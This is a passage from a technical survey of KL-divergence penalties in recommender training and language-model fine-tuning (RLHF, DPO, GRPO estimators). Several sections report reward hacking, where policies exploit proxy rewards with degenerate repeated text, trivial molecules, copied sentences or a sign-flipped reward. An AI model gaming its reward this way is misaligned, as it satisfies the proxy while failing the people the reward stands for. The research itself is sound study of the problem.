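|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated logging policy | 0.060 | 0.696 | – |
| KL penalty, β = 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.698 | 0.081 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.061 | 0.717 | 0.087 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.739 | 0.118 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.706 | 0.223 |
| Importance weights, capped at 30 | 0.030 | 0.690 | 0.504 |

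Reducing β to 0.1 improved the imputed reward at no cost in observed reward. The importance-weighted policy moved much further away and gained nothing on either measure. (The distance of 0.081 at β = 1,000 is probably just the difference between two separately trained networks, since rewards hardly matter there.)

The observed measure is biased toward policies that resemble the log, because it doesn't count a film the user would have loved but didn't rate next. On imputed reward, the importance-weighted policy scored nearly the same as the logging policy. Liang and Vlassis warn against reading much into the exact order of the policies, which depends on the model that filled in the ratings. They add that a policy far from the logging policy might do well with real users but would be much riskier to deploy.

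They also used records of clicks and purchases from two online shops. On the larger dataset, YooChoose, the method's top 20 recommendations included the item a customer bought next 54.7% of the time. The figure was 49.3% for the estimated logging policy and 34.4% for importance weighting. A rival method that combined unweighted imitation with the same value-learning loss reached 53.9%, so the exponential weights account for only a small part of the gain.

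### Forward KL when nobody knows the logging policy

Logs often come from a succession of older systems whose probabilities nobody recorded. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *A General Offline Reinforcement Learning Framework for Interactive Recommendation*, get around this by penalising the forward KL:

KL(μ‖π) = E_μ[ log μ(a|x) ] − E_μ[ log π(a|x) ].

The first term does not depend on the new policy. The second is the average log-probability that the new policy gives to the logged items, which we can compute from the log. Minimising the forward KL is therefore the same as supervised training on the log, so the penalty adds a supervised loss to reinforcement learning.

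Xiao and Wang compared several penalties on a sample of 200,000 YooChoose sessions and on RetailRocket, the other shop's data. The table shows how often the next logged item was among the top ten recommendations.

| Training | YooChoose sample | RetailRocket |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 37.9% | 26.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, no constraint | 33.2% | 21.7% |
| With reverse KL | 39.0% | 29.4% |
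| With forward KL | 41.8% | 31.5% |
| With reverse KL to an estimated logging policy, applied to future steps too | 42.2% | 32.0% |

Without a constraint, reinforcement learning did worse than imitation. The researchers attribute this to errors in the estimated value of actions that are rare in the log, the same problem that robotics researchers have with critics. The best method estimated the logging policy by supervised learning and used that estimate as the reference in the many-step penalised objective. Forward KL did nearly as well without needing this estimate. With forward KL, adjusting β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen limit worked better than any fixed β they tried. All these scores are biased toward the log, so they probably overstate the harm from removing the constraint.

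The missing probabilities are a practical problem in industry. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender trained partly on items that an older pipeline had shown. The pipeline was too complex for the developers to recover its probabilities, so they used the new model's current probabilities instead. This makes the importance ratio exactly 1, so training does not correct for the older pipeline's choices.

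### Matching a user's mix of genres

Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, proposed calibrated recommendation in 2018. In his example, a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films should get a list of recommendations that is about 70% romance and 30% action. A system that ranks films only by how likely the user is to want them may list only romance, because each romance film is the safer choice.

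Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, survey the research that followed. Most systems measure the mismatch as

KL(p‖q) = Σ_g p(g|u) · log[ p(g|u) / q(g|u) ],

where p(g|u) is the share of genre g in user u's history and q(g|u) is its share in the list. They then look for the list that maximises (1 − λ) · relevance − λ · KL(p‖q), where λ sets the importance of calibration. Usually they do this by re-ranking the 100 or so best candidates from an existing recommender.

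The reference in this formula is a target distribution over genres, not a policy, because it gives no rule for choosing a film. Two lists with no films in common have the same divergence if their genre mixes are the same. The two kinds of reference can have opposite effects. If the old recommender showed this user 95% romance, a penalty toward the logging policy would preserve that imbalance, while calibration would correct it.

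A list with no action films would have an infinite divergence, so Steck mixes 1% of the target into q. A list of ten romance films then has a divergence of 1.13. Replacing one of them with an action film lowers the divergence to 0.15, replacing three lowers it to zero, and replacing five gives 0.08.

Calibration can also follow from maximising the user's enjoyment. In *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) assume that the user wants romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3, and will watch only the best film on the list. If the values of films in the wanted genre follow an exponential distribution, the expected value of the best of n films grows roughly as log n. The best list therefore maximises 0.7 log a₁ + 0.3 log a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the numbers of romance and action films, which gives a 70/30 split.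 Apart from constants, this expression is −KL(p‖q), so in this model the calibration penalty and the user's enjoyment are the same objective. But if the values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the best split is about 60/40.

Calibration may preserve old tastes that no longer matter, and a user who has watched only one genre will get a less varied list. KL is one of many possible measures of mismatch. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach report a benchmark of 57 distance measures in which the same four, none of them KL, did best on every dataset.

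### Generative recommenders

Recent recommenders use training methods from language models. *MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives each product a code of three tokens, each with 256 possible values. A language model takes the codes of a customer's past items and generates the code of the next one. The researchers first train the model on purchase histories, then apply group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several candidates for each customer and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The objective includes the usual penalty, β · KL(π‖π_ref).

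This use of KL is similar to the one for logged data. Liang and Vlassis also used a model trained to predict logged items, as their estimate of the logging policy. GRPO differs in that it generates and scores new candidates, so it needs a reward for items that the customer may never have seen.

When Kong and colleagues used scores from an older recommendation model as part of the reward, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, which they suspect was reward hacking. They compared different rewards, sampling methods and training tasks but did not vary β, so their results don't show whether a stronger KL penalty would have helped.

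*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with real customers of the online retailer JD.com, using the company's click-prediction model as the reward. GRPO alone raised the predicted click score of the top ten items from 0.198 to 0.216. However, the top ten included the customer's actual next item less often (10.4% of cases, down from 11.0%), and invalid outputs rose from 0.08% to 0.89%. Adding a supervised loss on logged items raised the predicted score further, to 0.239, and kept the customer's next item in the top ten in 11.1% of cases.

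The researchers then developed AdaGRPO, which applies the supervised loss to every example but uses the reward only for those that meet two conditions. The recommender must have ranked the customer's actual next item outside its own top third, and the click model must rank that item highly and items generated for other customers near the bottom. In a preliminary analysis, re-ranking 50 candidates with the click model moved the correct item up by only half a place on average. In the roughly 12% of cases that met both conditions, it moved the item up by 23 places.

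JD.com compared each method with its existing system in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Change from the existing system | GRPO with supervised loss, 1–15 March | AdaGRPO, 24–31 March |
|---|---|---|
| Effective item page views | +0.09% | +0.43%* |
| Click-through rate | −0.09% | +0.27%* |
| Time spent | +0.01% | +0.23%* |
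| Product categories clicked | +0.16%* | +0.28%* |

The higher predicted score in the first test was not followed by a significant rise in engagement. The second method did better, but Xu and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because the tests ran at different times against different versions of the existing system.

These tests provide little evidence about the KL penalty. The paper's GRPO loss has no term for divergence from a reference policy, and neither test added or removed one. By the identity above, the supervised loss is a forward-KL penalty toward the logged behaviour, but both methods included it. The first test therefore shows only that such a penalty, at the strength JD.com chose, was not enough to turn a higher predicted score into clearly higher engagement.

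Reward models can still improve live recommendations. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a two-week test on the live-streaming service of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The system left the original generator unchanged as the reference policy and used a reward model to guide its choices during generation. Click-through rose by 0.39% and watch time by 0.69%.

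The best evidence from live systems on KL itself comes from advertising. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) describes a model that plans how to spend an advertiser's budget. In A/B tests that removed one constraint at a time, the KL constraint contributed 1.1% to the value of sales, and a separate limit on how sharply the model's outputs could change contributed 1.8%. With neither constraint, some plans overspent and others left much of the budget unused.

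## Why did language-model fine-tuning adopt the penalty?

Language-model fine-tuning adopted the penalty from work on music generation. In the mid-2010s, a network trained to imitate songs or text could produce convincing short passages, but its output had no overall structure. Reinforcement learning on a hand-written reward could add structure, but it tended to overwrite what the network had learned from data. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) borrowed KL control from Todorov, Kappen and others to try to add structure without losing what the network had learned.

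### Melodies and molecules

Jaques and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next note in melodies taken from 30,000 songs. They kept a frozen copy as the reference policy and trained another copy to maximise

E_π[reward]/c − KL(π‖π_ref).

Multiplying this by c gives the penalised objective with β = c. The reward was based on rules from a music composition textbook, such as staying in key and repeating motifs, with 100 subtracted for each excessively repeated note.

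In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes were part of an excessively repeated run. Training with the reference cut this to almost zero, and listeners found the new melodies significantly more pleasing. A network trained only on the rules also learned them, but it lost what the original network had learned from songs. The reference gave its notes a typical probability of about 0.026, which the researchers describe as essentially random because there were 38 options at each step. They tried several values of c and reported results for 0.5 because they thought those melodies sounded best.

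A second experiment generated drug-like molecules, written as strings of characters, with c = 2.85. The network learned to score well by writing "N" repeatedly or long chains of carbon, so the researchers added further penalties to the reward. The share of valid molecules then rose from 30% to 36%, but a standard score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42 because the molecules were too simple. A KL penalty does little to discourage outputs that are already likely under the reference, and Jaques and colleagues point out that carbon was already very likely under theirs.

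### Rewards learned from human choices

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) replaced hand-written rules with a reward model, a network that learns to predict which text people will prefer. Their reference policy was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model. For story-continuation tasks, they first fine-tuned it on books.

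Researchers removed the penalty in a test where the reward was a classifier's rating of how positive the text sounded. The policy answered every prompt with strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with a reward for entropy produced different gibberish with about the same score. Encouraging variety, as a penalty toward a uniform reference does, was therefore not enough, and the policy needed a reference that already produced English.

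Ziegler and colleagues also wanted the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. In their simplest set-up, the reward model had seen only text from the reference policy, so its scores for very different text were guesses. To address this, they also tried collecting new human choices as the policy changed, which helped with summaries but made little difference to story continuations. For the stories, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because the researchers asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

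Setting β was awkward, because runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. For some experiments the researchers therefore chose a target distance and adjusted β during training:

e_t = clip( (KL(π_t‖π_ref) − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_(t+1) = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t).

The clip function limits the relative error e_t to between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 10, a divergence of 11 raises β by 1%. A divergence of 15 would raise it by 5% without the clip, which limits each change to 2%. Thirty-five consecutive 2% increases would double β.

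The KL targets were 10 for cheerful continuations and 6 for vividly descriptive ones. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so a target of 10 works out to about 0.4 per token. For summaries, the researchers fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They had rescaled the rewards to have a variance of 1 on the reference policy's outputs, so these β values are relative to a known reward scale.

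Later researchers kept using adaptive control. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes runs in which β started between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers discarded any run that ended with a divergence above 20 because, in their experience, higher divergence was associated with repetitive reward hacking.

### InstructGPT

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) replaced the pretrained reference with a model that had also been fine-tuned on human-written summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) also used a fine-tuned reference, this time trained on demonstrations written by contractors, to produce InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions.

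Both teams trained their reward models on comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. If two responses to a prompt x have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and an advantage of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

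Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token, with β = 0.02. They also tested other values by asking people to rate the results. Ratings were poor when β was 0 or 2 and best when it was around 0.01 to 0.02.

A β of 0.02 is a weak penalty. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, the penalised optimum multiplies its relative probability by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Training probably stopped well short of that optimum. Ziegler and colleagues had compared their policies with an estimate of the optimum and found a significant gap after two million training samples, although longer training mostly closed it.

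Reinforcement learning also lowered InstructGPT's scores on several older benchmarks, despite the penalty. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the largest model scored 69.8 before any fine-tuning, 65.9 after learning from demonstrations and 52.0 after reinforcement learning (all with a few worked examples in the prompt). In a smaller model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, a hundred times the default, and used the original GPT-3 as the reference. The scores still did not fully recover, and the reward fell significantly.

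Continuing to train on pretraining text during reinforcement learning worked better, and brought the largest model's SQuAD score back to 69.9. This acts as a forward-KL penalty, like the supervised losses in recommender systems. Here it kept the model close to the pretraining text, including text unlike the reinforcement-learning prompts.

### Four claims about what the penalty does

By 2022 researchers had proposed at least four purposes for the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) repeats two of them: keeping the policy close to outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and preserving variety in the policy's outputs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives only the first when it introduces the penalty. Each purpose implies a prediction about what happens when β, the weight on the penalty, changes, so experiments can test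 it.

| Intended job | Proposed by | What we should see if the penalty does it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep text fluent | Ziegler and colleagues | Text becomes less coherent as β falls |
| Keep outputs where the learned reward is accurate | Ziegler and colleagues; Stiennon and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues | The learned reward and fresh human judgements diverge less at larger β |
| Preserve variety | Jaques and colleagues; Stiennon and colleagues | Repeated answers to one prompt differ more at larger β |
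| Retain what the model learned earlier | Jaques and colleagues | Scores on tasks outside the new training fall less at larger β |

A penalty could serve one of these purposes and fail at another. A model that always gives the same well-written answer is fluent but has no variety. A model can also stay fluent on its training prompts but get worse at translation, because the penalty is averaged only over those prompts. The gibberish experiment is good evidence that the penalty preserves fluency, at least when the reward doesn't depend on grammar, but it provides little evidence about whether the penalty preserves variety or other abilities.

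### The penalty as Bayesian inference

These are practical reasons to stay near the reference, but they do not explain why the penalty should be a KL divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derive the KL penalty in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-reward responses. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that a better reward would not prevent it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, we would not want a language model that could write only one text. They also argue that a full distribution is useful for translation and summarisation, where the best output might seem to be enough, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because a model's single most likely output is often poor.

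Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probability of each possibility before some evidence arrives. It multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to sum to one, giving the posterior.

Here the prior is the reference policy. The evidence is the statement "this response is good", and its likelihood for a response y is proportional to exp(r(x, y)/β). The posterior is then proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so it equals the penalised optimum π*.

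In the three-response example from the first section, the prior probabilities of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At β = 0.5, we can scale their likelihoods to 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.081, 0.110 and 0.100, and dividing these by their sum gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, the same probabilities as before.

When a posterior is too hard to compute, variational inference searches a family of tractable distributions for the one closest to it. In fine-tuning, the family is every policy that the network can represent, and closeness is measured by KL(π‖π*), where π* is the posterior. The policy that minimises this divergence also maximises the penalised objective (see the first section). Penalised reinforcement learning is therefore approximate Bayesian inference, and the KL term follows from choosing this prior and this likelihood.

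This reading separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. We could sample from the posterior without any fine-tuning, by drawing responses from the reference and keeping A, B and C with probabilities 0.135, 0.368 and 1. We would keep about 29% of the draws, and they would follow the posterior's proportions. We could also change the target by choosing a different likelihood. If a chatbot must never swear, a likelihood of 0 for responses with swearing and 1 for all others removes the swearing and leaves the relative probabilities of the other responses unchanged. When a fine-tuned model behaves badly, we can ask whether the target was wrong or the training failed to reach it.

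Korbak and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. They argue that reward maximisation without a KL term makes models degenerate, while a method that minimises the forward KL to a target distribution works about as well as penalised reinforcement learning without being equivalent to it. This is a good argument that the target distribution matters, but a weaker one against reinforcement learning, because the penalised objective is the same function whether or not it is called reinforcement learning.

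The Bayesian reading does not make the reward correct, because it treats whatever number the reward model outputs as evidence. The mathematics works equally well for a bad reward. Korbak and colleagues say that a reward model is always a proxy and that a language model can exploit the proxy's errors. They also concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. Halving β has the same effect as counting the evidence twice, and Bayes' rule does not determine how many times to count it.

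In one training run by Ziegler and colleagues, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, but training still held the model close to natural language. The researchers had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write fluent explicit text in response to any prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

In a subtler case, people comparing summaries favoured copied sentences, perhaps because they are quick to check, and the policy for summarising news articles learned to copy whole sentences 98% of the time. The penalty did not prevent either outcome.

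### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the closed-form optimum, solved for the reward as in the first section:

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

This doesn't look useful, because nobody can compute Z(x). However, the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Let y_w be the response that a person preferred and y_l the one they rejected. Both answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtracting one from the other removes it:

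r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log[ π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ].

Putting this difference into σ gives the probability of the person's choice in terms of the two policies alone. DPO replaces the unknown π* with the policy being trained, π, and minimises the average over the dataset of

−log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

We can check the cancellation on responses C and A at β = 0.5. The optimal policy makes C 3.43 times as likely as the reference policy does, and A 0.464 times as likely. The ratio of these factors is 7.39, and its logarithm is 2. Multiplying this by β gives 1, the difference between the two rewards, without using Z.

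The loss contains β and the reference policy, but training never computes a KL divergence or samples from the new policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore calls the KL constraint implicit. β still determines how far a given preference should move the policy. To represent a 73% preference, the log of the probability ratio between the two responses has to change by 1/β, which is 2 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.1.

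The equivalence with the penalised objective has limits. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so halving the probabilities of both responses leaves it unchanged, even though the lost probability has to go to other responses. The equivalence also assumes that the strength of each preference can be estimated from the data. If each pair appears only once in the dataset, its loss keeps falling as the difference grows, whatever the value of β, so the end of training or the limits of the network have to stop the policy from drifting away from the reference.

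Rafailov and colleagues measured the divergence separately in a test of writing positive film reviews. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. The models they fine-tuned had at most 6 billion parameters.

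Choosing β remains a problem in DPO, as it was for Ziegler and colleagues. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) adjust β for each pair of responses because they consider a single fixed value a limitation. They report better results on general chatbot benchmarks than DPO and earlier methods that relax the penalty.

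## How is the penalty computed, and does common code optimise it?

PPO and GRPO, unlike DPO, need a KL divergence at every update. The exact sum is infeasible to compute, so training code estimates it from responses the policy generates. Developers choose a formula for the estimate and where to put it in the code. Several popular combinations of formula and placement do not optimise the penalised objective.

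### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas. Let w be the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, π_ref/π. Then

K1 = −log w, K2 = (log w)²/2, K3 = w − 1 − log w.

Suppose the policy gives token A probability 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25. Then w is 0.5, K1 is log 2 = 0.693, K2 is 0.693²/2 = 0.240, and K3 is 0.5 − 1 + 0.693 = 0.193. The estimates only need to be right on average, so the table adds a second token, B, which has the remaining probability.

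| | Policy | Reference | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| Token B | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

The exact KL divergence is 0.144. K1 and K3 are unbiased, meaning that their averages equal this value, while K2's average is a little too high. K1 is negative for B, so a small sample can give a negative estimate even though KL divergence is never negative. K3 adds w − 1 to K1. This term averages to zero and keeps every K3 estimate at or above zero.

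Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, K1's standard deviation was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.4 times for K2 and K3. When it was 0.5, the ratios were 2 for K1 and 1.7 for K2 and K3, but K2's estimates were 25% too high on average. K3 therefore looked like the best choice for measuring KL. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that K3's variance can be infinite when the policy rarely gives responses that the reference often gives.

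### An accurate estimate can have the wrong gradient

Training uses the gradient of the KL divergence, the rate at which it changes as the policy's parameters change. KL is an average over the policy's own samples, so a change in the policy has two effects. It changes the estimate for each response, and it changes how often each response comes up. For an unbiased estimator K, the product rule gives

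∇KL = E_π[ ∇K ] + E_π[ K · ∇log π ].

Code that adds K to the loss and differentiates it computes only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed. Subtracting K from the reward instead gives only the second term, because policy-gradient methods treat the reward as a fixed number. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) identify the first approach in GRPO's published pseudocode and in two open-source training projects, TRL and Open Instruct.

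In the example, let p be the policy's probability for A. At p = 0.5, the true KL divergence increases at a rate of log 3, or about 1.10, with respect to p. The table shows the average rate that each version of the code would compute.

| | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| K2 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| K3 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

K1 is correct when used in the reward, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. If it is put in the loss instead, it adds noise to the gradient but has no effect on average. The reference has no trainable parameters, so differentiating K1 leaves only ∇log π, which averages to zero because probabilities sum to one.

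Putting K2 in the loss also gives the right gradient if the samples come from the current policy, even though K2's average does not equal the KL divergence. Liu and colleagues recommend using either K2 in the loss or K1 in the reward.

K3 in the loss gives 1.00, which is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). (Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse", the opposite of the usual convention.) K3 in the reward gives the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. When the policy is near the reference, the two gradients almost cancel, so there is hardly any penalty.

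When the policy is further from the reference, using K3 in the reward can push the policy in the wrong direction. If the policy's probability for A fell to 0.05, a correct penalty would raise it. But K3 is large whenever the policy produces A, because 0.05 is far below the reference's 0.25, so subtracting K3 from the reward trains the policy to produce A even less often.

### What GRPO penalises

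Nearly every GRPO implementation puts K3 in the loss, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models.

A correct reverse-KL gradient weights each sampled token by log(π/π_ref), while GRPO's gradient uses 1 − π_ref/π. The two weights are nearly equal when the policies are close. If the policy makes a token 100 times as likely as the reference does, the weights are 4.6 and 0.99, so GRPO's penalty is much weaker. If the policy makes it 100 times less likely, they are −4.6 and −99, so one rare token can cause a very large update.

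A forward-KL penalty also changes the optimum, which Tang and Munos give as π(y) = β · π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The table applies this formula to the three responses from the first section.

| | Reverse KL, β = 0.5 | Forward KL, β = 0.5 | Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | Forward KL, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A (reward 0) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.0003 | 0.06 |
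| Response B (reward 0.5) | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Response C (reward 1) | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

At β = 0.1, the worst response has a probability of 6% under the forward penalty, about 200 times its probability under the reverse penalty. The same β therefore has a different effect under each penalty.

This comparison treats a response as a single action, but GRPO applies its penalty token by token, and early tokens affect which tokens follow. An ordinary first word might lead the policy to a passage that the reference would hardly ever write. A correct penalty on the whole response would discourage that first word by weighting each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end. A token-level loss counts only the token's own divergence. Tang and Munos conclude that GRPO's term is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

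These errors matter more as the policy moves further from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. Using K3 in the loss gave similar rewards to using the correct gradient at any given KL divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them, which started out large. Using K3 in the loss made little progress. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, and gradients for the whole response reduced it faster.

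But reducing KL faster does not necessarily help a model learn a task better. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) argue that penalising the whole response does not help long reasoning, where rewards are reliable. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, using a reference that was slowly updated toward the policy. Accuracy was 34.8% with a token-level penalty and 10.6% with WARP, an earlier method that penalises the whole response.

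Zhang and Ba then reduced the noise by computing each token's KL exactly over the 32 most likely tokens and sampling the rest. Forward KL reached 42.3% and reverse KL 36.4%. Reverse KL caught up only with an extra term that moved probability toward less likely tokens. So although GRPO's forward-like gradient doesn't match the stated objective, it may still be a useful penalty.

### Four versions in training

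In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested K1 and K3 in both places. They trained the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with a verifiable reward. They used freshly generated responses and varied β from 0.05 to 1.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Unstable at some values of β for both models |
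| K3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Stable |

Shah and colleagues suggest that K1 in the loss failed because it adds noise. They did not test K2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports similar trouble with K1 in the loss in a smaller experiment on diffusion language models, where the KL estimate fell sharply below zero and the gradients kept growing.

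Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward scored higher. The next table gives its average relative improvement over K3 in the loss. A relative improvement of 19% would raise a score of 40 to about 48.

| Model | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (β = 0.05) | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

*What Broke & Why* recommends putting KL in the reward partly because of a large gain outside the training domain. In these experiments, only Qwen had such a gain. Llama improved mostly on mathematics, so the results don't show that a correct gradient is especially good for generalisation.

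Another run supports the idea that the biased gradient causes the problem, rather than K3 itself. Using K3 in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the product rule, which makes the gradient correct. With β = 0.1 on Qwen, this version did better on every test than using K3 only in the loss.

However, these comparisons held β fixed without controlling how far the policy moved. A larger β lowered scores with both stable versions. K3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it restrained the policy more at the same β, and a smaller β might have narrowed the gap. On a separate code-reasoning task, training without a penalty did best.

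K1 in the reward can also fail, depending on the rest of the algorithm. For each group of responses to the same prompt, GRPO usually subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If every response is correct and the code has already subtracted the penalties, the rewards differ only in those penalties. The division then cancels β, so a β of 0.001 has the same effect as a β of 1.

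Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, tried this arrangement on three Qwen3 models, and training collapsed on all three. Shah and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiments because their algorithm subtracts an average without dividing by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues propose normalising only the task reward, then subtracting, at each token, β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end.

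### Samples from an older policy

Even a correct formula can fail when the samples come from a different policy than the one being trained. When a run makes several updates per batch, all but the first use responses from an older policy, π_old. The generation software may also compute slightly different probabilities from the training software.

In the two-token example, suppose the samples were drawn when the policy still matched the reference, so A makes up 25% of them instead of 50%. K3 then averages 0.119 instead of 0.144. K1 averages −0.131, although a KL divergence cannot be negative.

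*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, corrects for this with an importance weight, like those used on recommender logs:

(π/π_old) · (w − 1 − log w).

The weight is 2 for A and 2/3 for B, which brings the average back to 0.144. The weight also corrects the direction of the gradient. Because it contains the current policy, differentiating the product gives both terms of the product rule. The w terms cancel, and each token's weight in the gradient becomes (π/π_old) · log(π/π_ref). DeepSeek's developers explain that the original K3 gives unbounded weights to tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference, which makes updates noisy and training unstable.

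Zhang and Ba point out that differentiating the weight changes the gradient from forward to reverse KL even when the samples aren't stale and the weight is exactly 1 because π_old equals π.

The correction applies to one token at a time, so it doesn't account for the earlier tokens also having come from π_old, or for a token's effect on later ones. Weighting whole responses would address this, but Shah and colleagues note that such weights vary enormously for long texts. DeepSeek made several other changes to stabilise training and varied β by domain, so we can't tell from the model's results how much this correction helped.

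Samples are especially stale in asynchronous training, where some machines generate responses while others update the policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on Countdown, a number puzzle, with β = 0.005 and three levels of delay. Training was unstable with no penalty, K1 in the loss or K3 in the reward. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept it stable, although neither gives an unbiased gradient on stale samples. Qwen2.5-7B behaved the same way on mathematics, and K1 in the reward again scored higher than K3 in the loss.

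### Ablations that report only "with KL" and "without KL"

An ablation removes one component to find out what it contributes. Yao and colleagues' results show that an ablation of the KL penalty can be misleading if it includes only one implementation. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 answers was correct.

| Model and test | No penalty | K3 in the loss | Yao and colleagues' version |
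|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 86.2 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, MATH500 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

K3 in the loss raised the smaller model's scores on all six of the study's tests and lowered the larger model's on all six. The larger model scored highest on every test with the third version, which also penalises KL. An ablation on that model with only the first two columns would miss this result and suggest that the KL penalty is harmful.

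If the "with KL" run used K1 in the loss, neither run had a working penalty, and any difference between them came from noise. If it used K3 in the reward, a collapse may have come from a gradient that pushed the policy away from the reference. Readers therefore need to know the estimator, its placement, β, whether the code normalised the reward after subtracting the penalty, and how old the samples were. Most GRPO ablations use K3 in the loss, so they test something closer to a forward-KL penalty than to the penalised objective.

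## Does the penalty stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward?

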